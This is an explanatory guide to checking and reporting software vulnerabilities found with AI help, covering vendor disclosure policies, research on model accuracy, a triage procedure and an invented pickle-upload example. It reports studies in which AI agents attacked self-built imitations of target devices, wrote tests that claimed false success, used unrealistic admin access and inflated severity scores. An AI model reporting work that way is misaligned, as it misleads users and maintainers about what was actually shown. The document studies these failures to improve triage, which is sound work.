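OpenAI and Anthropic also search other people's software for flaws and have published rules for reporting the ones they find. The table compares OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) with Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks an AI-found flaw | A security engineer | Generally a human security researcher |
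| What the report contains | Impact, affected versions and, where possible, steps or a proof of concept | A label saying that AI found the flaw and, where possible, a candidate patch |
| Large batches | No stated limit | Anthropic first tries to agree on a pace with the maintainer |
| Publication | No fixed date, usually with the maintainer's consent | 30 days after the report for high and critical flaws, 45 for others, or earlier if a patch is out |
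| If nobody answers | May publish or inform an authority | Aims to contact a coordinator after 15 days, then publishes at the deadline |

Both companies generally have a person review the model's reports before they reach maintainers. Anthropic makes an exception for OSS Scanner, which sends unreviewed reports to projects that opt in (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). A chatbot user has no security engineer to review reports, which is a reason for the assistant to test at least as carefully as the companies do.

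Anthropic also publishes its results. It says that by 2 November 2026 its models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities, and that outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2 per cent as valid. A user could overestimate from this figure how often Claude is right about vulnerabilities, because findings counted as valid can include real bugs that fall outside a project's threat model. By that standard, 41 of the scanner's 45 findings in curl might have counted as valid, though curl's team accepted only five as vulnerabilities.

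According to the same figures, Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 reports, 3,225 of them (63 per cent) without the independent check by an outside firm. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Anthropic warns that the reports sent without outside review may contain false positives.

Anthropic's 30- and 45-day deadlines apply to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. Until then it allows 90 days. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the 90-day window was based on the assumption that other people were unlikely to find the same flaw, and that its researchers now see such duplicate discoveries more often. It gives no figures, but the duplicate reports on the kernel's security list also suggest an increase. Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws, is shortening its deadline more slowly, to 60 days in February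 2027 and 30 in January 2028, according to Arghire's *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (2026).

Thirty days is very short for volunteers. Even curl, with a full-time lead developer, needed 29 days for its serious upload flaw. Of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported by November, it knew of 629 that maintainers had patched, about 12 per cent. Many of the other reports may have been recent, but some reports of high or critical flaws were already more than 90 days old. Anthropic is giving the maintainers who received those reports 30 more days before it publishes. It tries to ease the pressure by sending patches, and it may grant 14 extra days to a maintainer who is making progress.

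A shorter deadline also does nothing for flaws that nobody has reported yet. In June, Anthropic had about 23,000 candidate flaws, and VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, asked how many of them attackers would find and exploit before Anthropic got to them. Anthropic has since added about 15,000 more. Many may be false, since Anthropic's *About this dashboard* counts every distinct crash or hypothesis, but nobody can tell which without checking them. Anthropic's bottleneck is human review, so faster publication can't clear the backlog.

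An assistant should not put Anthropic's 30-day deadline into a first report of a flaw that nobody has confirmed, even if the user has read about the policy and wants to copy it. Anthropic sets that deadline for flaws that a researcher has usually confirmed, often with a patch attached, and it defers to the maintainer in most disagreements about severity. The assistant can suggest that the user ask the maintainer when they expect to have an answer.

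## What the cases share, and a triage procedure worked through on one report

In most of these cases, somebody skipped a check that would have taken at most an afternoon. Allan Brooks never decrypted a message that another person had encrypted. Whoever sent curl the HTTP/3 report never searched for the function named in the report.

| Case | Was the flaw real? | Check made or skipped | Who received it | Who bore the cost |
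|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri website, 2021 | Yes | Renaud confirmed it with three educators and an expert | The department that ran the site | Renaud, whom the governor threatened |
| Allan Brooks, 2025 | No | Nobody completed a decryption test | Government agencies and strangers on LinkedIn | Brooks |
| HTTP/3 report to curl, 2025 | No | The sender did not look for the function | curl's security team, privately | Maintainers |
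| OSS Scanner's 45 findings, 2026 | Five were vulnerabilities | The scanner supplied reproducers but misjudged what an attacker gains | curl, which had signed up | Maintainers |
| curl's upload flaw, 2026 | Yes | The finder supplied a working demonstration | curl's security team, privately | Maintainers, for a month |
| AI-found kernel bugs, 2026 | Mostly real bugs | Many reporters had not read the threat model | The private security list | The security team |
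| Bynario's Mac flaw, 2026 | Probably | Bynario's evidence is not public | Nobody, until press interest led Apple to make contact | Possibly Mac users |

Few of the people who skipped a check suffered for it. Brooks did, though ChatGPT had made most of the mistakes. Elsewhere the harm fell on maintainers, and later on honest finders, when Google stopped paying for reports and Apple limited them. Users therefore have little reason to check a report before they send it, so the assistant should check it without being asked. Renaud checked carefully, told the right people and still faced a criminal investigation, so even a good procedure can't remove all the risk.

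### Where the cases conflict

The cases differ most on secrecy. Curl's maintainers want minor flaws reported in public, while the kernel's developers want the fix for an AI-found bug posted publicly and the reproducer kept private. Apple pays no bounty if the details become public before a fix, and publishing a flaw in a clinic's website would mainly help thieves.

In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, doubts that secrecy still matters much. He argues that maintainers owed finders a quick answer because finders offered rare insight and kept it secret. Now anyone, including attackers, can get the same insight from a language model. The hard part is working out which findings are real, and he suspects attackers struggle with this too.

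That last point weakens his case. If attackers have long lists of candidates and can't tell which ones work, a public report with a working reproducer identifies one that does. His argument supports publishing fixes early better than it supports publishing attacks. It also doesn't apply to the clinic, because outsiders can't run a model over code they can't see. Private reporting therefore remains the right default for a project with no written policy.

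The advice on doubtful reports conflicts too. CERT/CC and the kernel's developers would rather read a weak report than miss a real flaw, but Apple may suspend people who send too many. Valsorda thinks picking through a security inbox is now about as productive as picking through a model's raw output. Checking a finding before reporting it satisfies both sides. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects, and a user with one finding has far less to check.

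The advice on how far to test differs between cases because it depends on whose system and data the next test would touch. Curl's maintainers want a thorough reproducer, while the clinic's patient should stop at one page.

### How well models reproduce known flaws

Researchers have measured how often assistants get these checks wrong. *CyberGym* (2025) gave AI agents the code of real software projects and descriptions of 1,507 known vulnerabilities, and asked them to write a test that triggered each one. The best agents succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. Claude Mythos Preview later reached 83 per cent with one attempt per task, according to a web page, also called *CyberGym*, that reproduces Anthropic's results.

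Those agents started with the right code, whereas *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave five models only the CVE number of a flaw in a device such as a router or camera. The agent had to find the device's software, get it running on another machine and trigger the flaw. Each model tried each of 30 flaws three times, for a total of 450 runs. In 45 per cent of them, the agent wrote its own imitation of the device or its flaw and attacked that. Such a run can produce a genuine crash and a convincing report, but neither is evidence about the device itself. Only 8 of the 150 combinations of model and flaw led to a real reproduction.

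In 14 of the 15 runs on one Xiaomi flaw, the model treated the software as unavailable and built an imitation without trying to download it. In the other run, the model tried and found the software on the company's public server. The models tested, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are no longer the newest, but the stronger ones were not reliably less likely to build imitations. So a user should ask an assistant where the code it tested came from.

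A reproducer can mislead in other ways. *PoC-Gym* (2026) describes test programs that report success even when they haven't triggered the flaw. *RECEIPT* (2026) found that agents looking for flaws in web applications sometimes used administrator powers that a realistic attacker would lack. Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, describes a test that seemed to show a cryptographic library leaking a secret but had only detected its own calculation.

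Attempts to reproduce a flaw often fail even when the flaw is real. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), agents reproduced just over half of 100 exploitable kernel flaws and had particular trouble with bugs that depend on timing. In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025), human participants followed published reports of known vulnerabilities, and in 50.7 per cent of cases they had to add something themselves before the flaw appeared.

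### How well models judge reports

Models too often accept reports that read well. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 1,989 HackerOne reports, using only their text. GPT-5 accepted 91 per cent of the valid reports and about 72 per cent of the invalid ones. Its accuracy was 82 per cent, lower than the 86 per cent it would have scored by accepting every report. Many of the errors involved products outside a programme's scope, which can't be determined from the report alone. Giving models a list of common reasons for rejection helped.

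Models also exaggerate severity. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) had eight models score 240 reports whose CVSS ratings the vendor and the finder had agreed on. At best, a model chose the right severity level for 49.6 per cent of the reports, while always answering "medium" would have been right for 39.2 per cent. Every model scored at least 45 per cent of the reports too high, whichever prompt wording the researchers used. With a worked example in the prompt, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws. The researchers point out that a high score needs only one plausible route to disaster, while a low score requires the absence of any such route, which a report rarely establishes.

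Most of these models, including GPT-4o, were old, but the researchers also tested Claude Opus 5.5 on four reports. One described a website that let users change their email address without entering a password. Claude scored the flaw 6.1, reasoning that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the reporter had not claimed. When the researchers rewrote the report to separate what the test had shown from what the reporter claimed might follow, Claude's score fell to 4.2. Experts also disagreed about this flaw, with published scores of 3.5 and 8.1.

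Models reviewing their own findings also commonly make the opposite error, rejecting reports that are correct. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) tested 24 combinations of model and software twice each on one company's code, and had each model recheck what it had found. False security findings made up between 5.5 and 34.5 per cent of the reports the models kept, depending on the model. The models explicitly rejected 1,232 reports, and later review found that 680 of those were correct. Many of the 680 duplicated findings the model had kept, so the real loss was about one in ten confirmed findings. Over two runs, the best model found 60 per cent of the 265 confirmed security flaws, so a model's statement that it checked the code and found nothing is weak reassurance.

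A model can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 228 samples of vulnerable and repaired code and found that 30.3 per cent of correct verdicts relied on faulty reasoning. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly identified a function as vulnerable but attributed the flaw to the wrong line and described the faulty line as "good practice". A programmer who trusted this explanation would have repaired the wrong line.

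Asking more models doesn't settle whether a flaw is real. Agarwal used more than 80 AI agents to look for flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. All ten agents assigned to review one finding agreed that an attacker could learn about an encrypted message by sending altered copies and comparing the library's responses. Another agent then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases, in which the supposedly different responses were identical. In another project, agents unanimously rejected a real flaw because they thought an attacker would need a file of at least 174 megabytes to trigger it. An agent with different instructions found a way to trigger it with 4.8 kilobytes, and the flaw received a CVE. Agarwal worked alone, and these are single incidents, but in both, a concrete trigger or test was better evidence than agreement.

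How the user describes the finding also matters. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites an experiment in which Shahriar and colleagues gave eight models cues, such as a claim that an earlier analysis had marked a function "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". The cues mainly changed how readily the models flagged code and did little to help them tell vulnerable code from safe code. An assistant should therefore examine the code before it considers what the user, or another chatbot, has concluded.

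### What each check adds

Of 100 reports in roughly the proportions curl saw in 2026, 15 would be vulnerabilities, 43 plain bugs and 42 neither. We assume that a reproducer works for 95 per cent of the vulnerabilities, 90 per cent of the plain bugs and 2 per cent of the rest. The assistant then checks whether the problem crosses a trust boundary, and we assume that 90 per cent of the remaining vulnerabilities and 15 per cent of the other remaining reports pass this check.

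| | Vulnerabilities | Plain bugs | Neither | Chance of a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 15 | 43 | 42 | 15% |
| Reproducer works | 14.25 | 38.7 | 0.84 | 26% |
| Boundary check passed too | 12.83 | 5.81 | 0.13 | 68% |

The chance in each row is the number of vulnerabilities divided by the row's total, so the second row's is 14.25 / (14.25 + 38.7 + 0.84), or about 26 per cent. A working reproducer removes almost all the reports that describe nothing wrong, but it raises the chance of a vulnerability only to about one in four, because plain bugs reproduce too. Most of the increase in that chance comes from the boundary check.

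The result depends on how strict that second check is. If it passed 72 per cent of everything else, which is the share of invalid reports that GPT-5 accepted, the final figure would be 31 per cent instead of 68. The figure could also fall this way if the same model wrote the reproducer and judged the boundary in one conversation, carrying a mistake over.

About two of the 15 vulnerabilities fail one of the checks and end up among some 81 rejected reports. A rejected report therefore still has nearly a 3 per cent chance of describing a vulnerability. That is low enough to dismiss a report of a minor flaw, but not a report of one that might let a stranger take over a server.

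### The procedure

1. Ask what the user observed, and on which version. "It crashed when I opened this file" is an observation, but "a chatbot told me it could crash" is not.
2. Write down separately what somebody saw and what somebody concluded from it. "Attackers could take over the server" belongs in the second list until a test moves it.
3. Check that the code exists in the current version and does what the user says. If it doesn't, tell the user and stop.
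4. Reproduce the problem on a system the user controls, then do a control run: change the one thing that is supposed to cause the problem, and confirm that the problem goes away.
5. Ask what an attacker gains that they didn't already have, and read the project's threat model. If the answer is nothing, it is a plain bug.
6. Search the project's issues, recent changes and advisories for the same problem.
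7. Look up where the project wants this kind of report today.
8. Draft a short report that keeps to what the tests showed.
9. Tell the user what would change the verdict.

The control run catches many misleading reproducers. If the test also "succeeds" on a repaired version, or with harmless input, it is measuring something other than the reported flaw. *Mjolnir* (2026), a system of AI agents that looks for flaws in security chips, has further rules that an assistant can borrow. It rejects a reproducer that changes the product's own code, imitates the part under test, or calls an internal function directly when the public entry point would have cleaned the input first. A failed reproducer is reason to close a finding only if the attempt uncovered something that blocks the attack.

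Any patch in the report needs the same test. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler's guide for OpenSSF, cites a 1Password study of complex vulnerabilities in which AI-written patches fully worked only 26 per cent of the time when the repair had to touch several parts of the code. A later review objected to how the study had instructed the models, and found that 86 per cent of the patches blocked the attack supplied with the task. Both figures can be right, since a patch can stop one attack and still allow another. The assistant should therefore offer the patch as a suggestion and list the tests it passed.

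The last step matters because verdicts change. One Friday in April, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability in curl and then decided that it was "just a bug", as he reported in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*. A user who knows what the verdict depends on can come back with the missing fact without arguing the whole case again.

### When to leave the procedure

If there are signs that someone is already using the flaw, such as logins nobody recognises or files that appeared overnight, containing the damage comes before reproducing the flaw. The user should alert whoever runs the system, who can disconnect it and keep the logs. The user should also tell the maintainers at once, even without a reproducer, and describe the signs without claiming more than they show.

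If strangers' personal data is visible on a live site, the user should skip the fourth step and report only what they have already seen, as in the case of the patient on the clinic's website.

Like Brooks, a user who hasn't slept or eaten because of a discovery needs rest and one outside test that could prove the discovery wrong. The assistant should still look at the code, because a distressed person may be right. If the user might harm themselves, the assistant should get them help before looking at the code.

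### One report with two endings

Gullwatch is an invented web program that birdwatching clubs use to log sightings. Tomas, also invented, maintains one club's website. At 11 p.m. he writes to an assistant: "I've found a critical hole in Gullwatch. Anyone can take over any server that runs it. Another chatbot scored it 9.8. Should I email all the clubs?"

"I'd hold off on emailing anyone for now," the assistant answers. "If you're right, the email could reach attackers too, and the clubs would have no fix to install. What did you see happen, and on which version?"

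Tomas hasn't seen anything happen. He gave the other chatbot `cache.py` from version 3.2, and it picked out a line that loads saved maps with pickle, a Python format for storing data. A pickle file can contain instructions that run as soon as a program loads it.

"Then we know the line is risky," the assistant writes, "but we're only guessing that a stranger can reach it." It finds the same line in version 3.4, the newest, and no earlier report of the problem. Under the project's SECURITY.md, people should report vulnerabilities through a private form and everything else on the public tracker.

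With Tomas's permission, the assistant installs a fresh copy of 3.4 on his laptop, without any club data. It places a file named `gulls.cache` in the map folder. The file's only instruction is to create an empty file called `canary.txt`. When the assistant opens the map, `canary.txt` appears. The assistant deletes it, replaces `gulls.cache` with an ordinary saved map and opens the map again. This time, `canary.txt` does not appear.

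"So it's true!" Tomas writes. "Partly," the assistant replies. "I put that file there from your own account, so I still have to find out whether a visitor could do the same."

In the first ending, a visitor can't write to the map folder. The assistant reads every part of Gullwatch that writes there and finds that the program creates those files itself, from dates and numbers. Photos go to a different folder, under names that Gullwatch assigns. The assistant reports, "Only the account that runs Gullwatch can write to the map folder, and whoever controls that account can already run programs. I think this is an ordinary bug. It's worth fixing, but I see no reason to warn the clubs."

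Tomas asks about the 9.8 severity score. The assistant explains that the score assumes a stranger can reach that line of code, and that it found no way to do so. Tomas asks what happens if it missed one. The assistant says the flaw would then be serious, and that the signs to look for are an add-on that saves uploads in the map folder or a server where several clubs share that folder. If Tomas finds either, they should report the flaw privately instead of posting it. Tomas then writes on the public tracker that `cache.py` loads maps with pickle, that he found no way for a visitor to exploit this in 3.4, and that a format that can't carry instructions would be safer.

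In the second ending, the photo page saves uploads in the map folder, keeps the visitor's file name and doesn't require a login. From a logged-out browser, the assistant uploads the test file to the photo page as `gulls.cache`. When it opens the map, the canary appears. It then clears the folder, deletes the canary and uploads the same file as `gulls.jpg`, which the map ignores.

"A visitor can run commands on the server," the assistant writes. "You were right to worry, and I'd expect the maintainers to rate this high or critical. Let's send it through their private form tonight." Tomas wants to try it on his club's site to make sure, but the assistant asks him not to. "Your test on the laptop has already given the maintainers what they need, and the site holds other people's data. But you run that site, so you can switch off photo uploads until there's a fix. I'd also check the map folder.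 If it contains a file that Gullwatch didn't make, somebody may have got in already, so it would be best to leave the file there and tell me."

Tomas finds nothing unusual. The assistant asks him to explain the flaw in his own words, corrects one file name and adds the test results:

```text
Subject: Gullwatch 3.4: visitors can run code via photo upload

A visitor who isn't logged in can upload a file named gulls.cache as a photo. When somebody opens the map, Gullwatch loads the file and runs the code inside it.

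I tested this on a fresh copy of 3.4 on my own laptop. The attached file only creates an empty canary.txt. If I upload it as gulls.jpg, nothing happens.

The cause seems to be load_map() in cache.py, which uses pickle.
I haven't tested other versions or any live site, and I don't
know whether anyone is exploiting this. An AI assistant helped
me find and test it.
```

Tomas asks what to do if the maintainers say the flaw isn't serious. The assistant suggests asking them why, because they would be right to lower the rating if a normal installation blocks uploads from strangers and his copy didn't. It adds that a reply could take several days and a fix several weeks. It suggests trying another maintainer, and then CERT/CC, if nobody has answered after a week.
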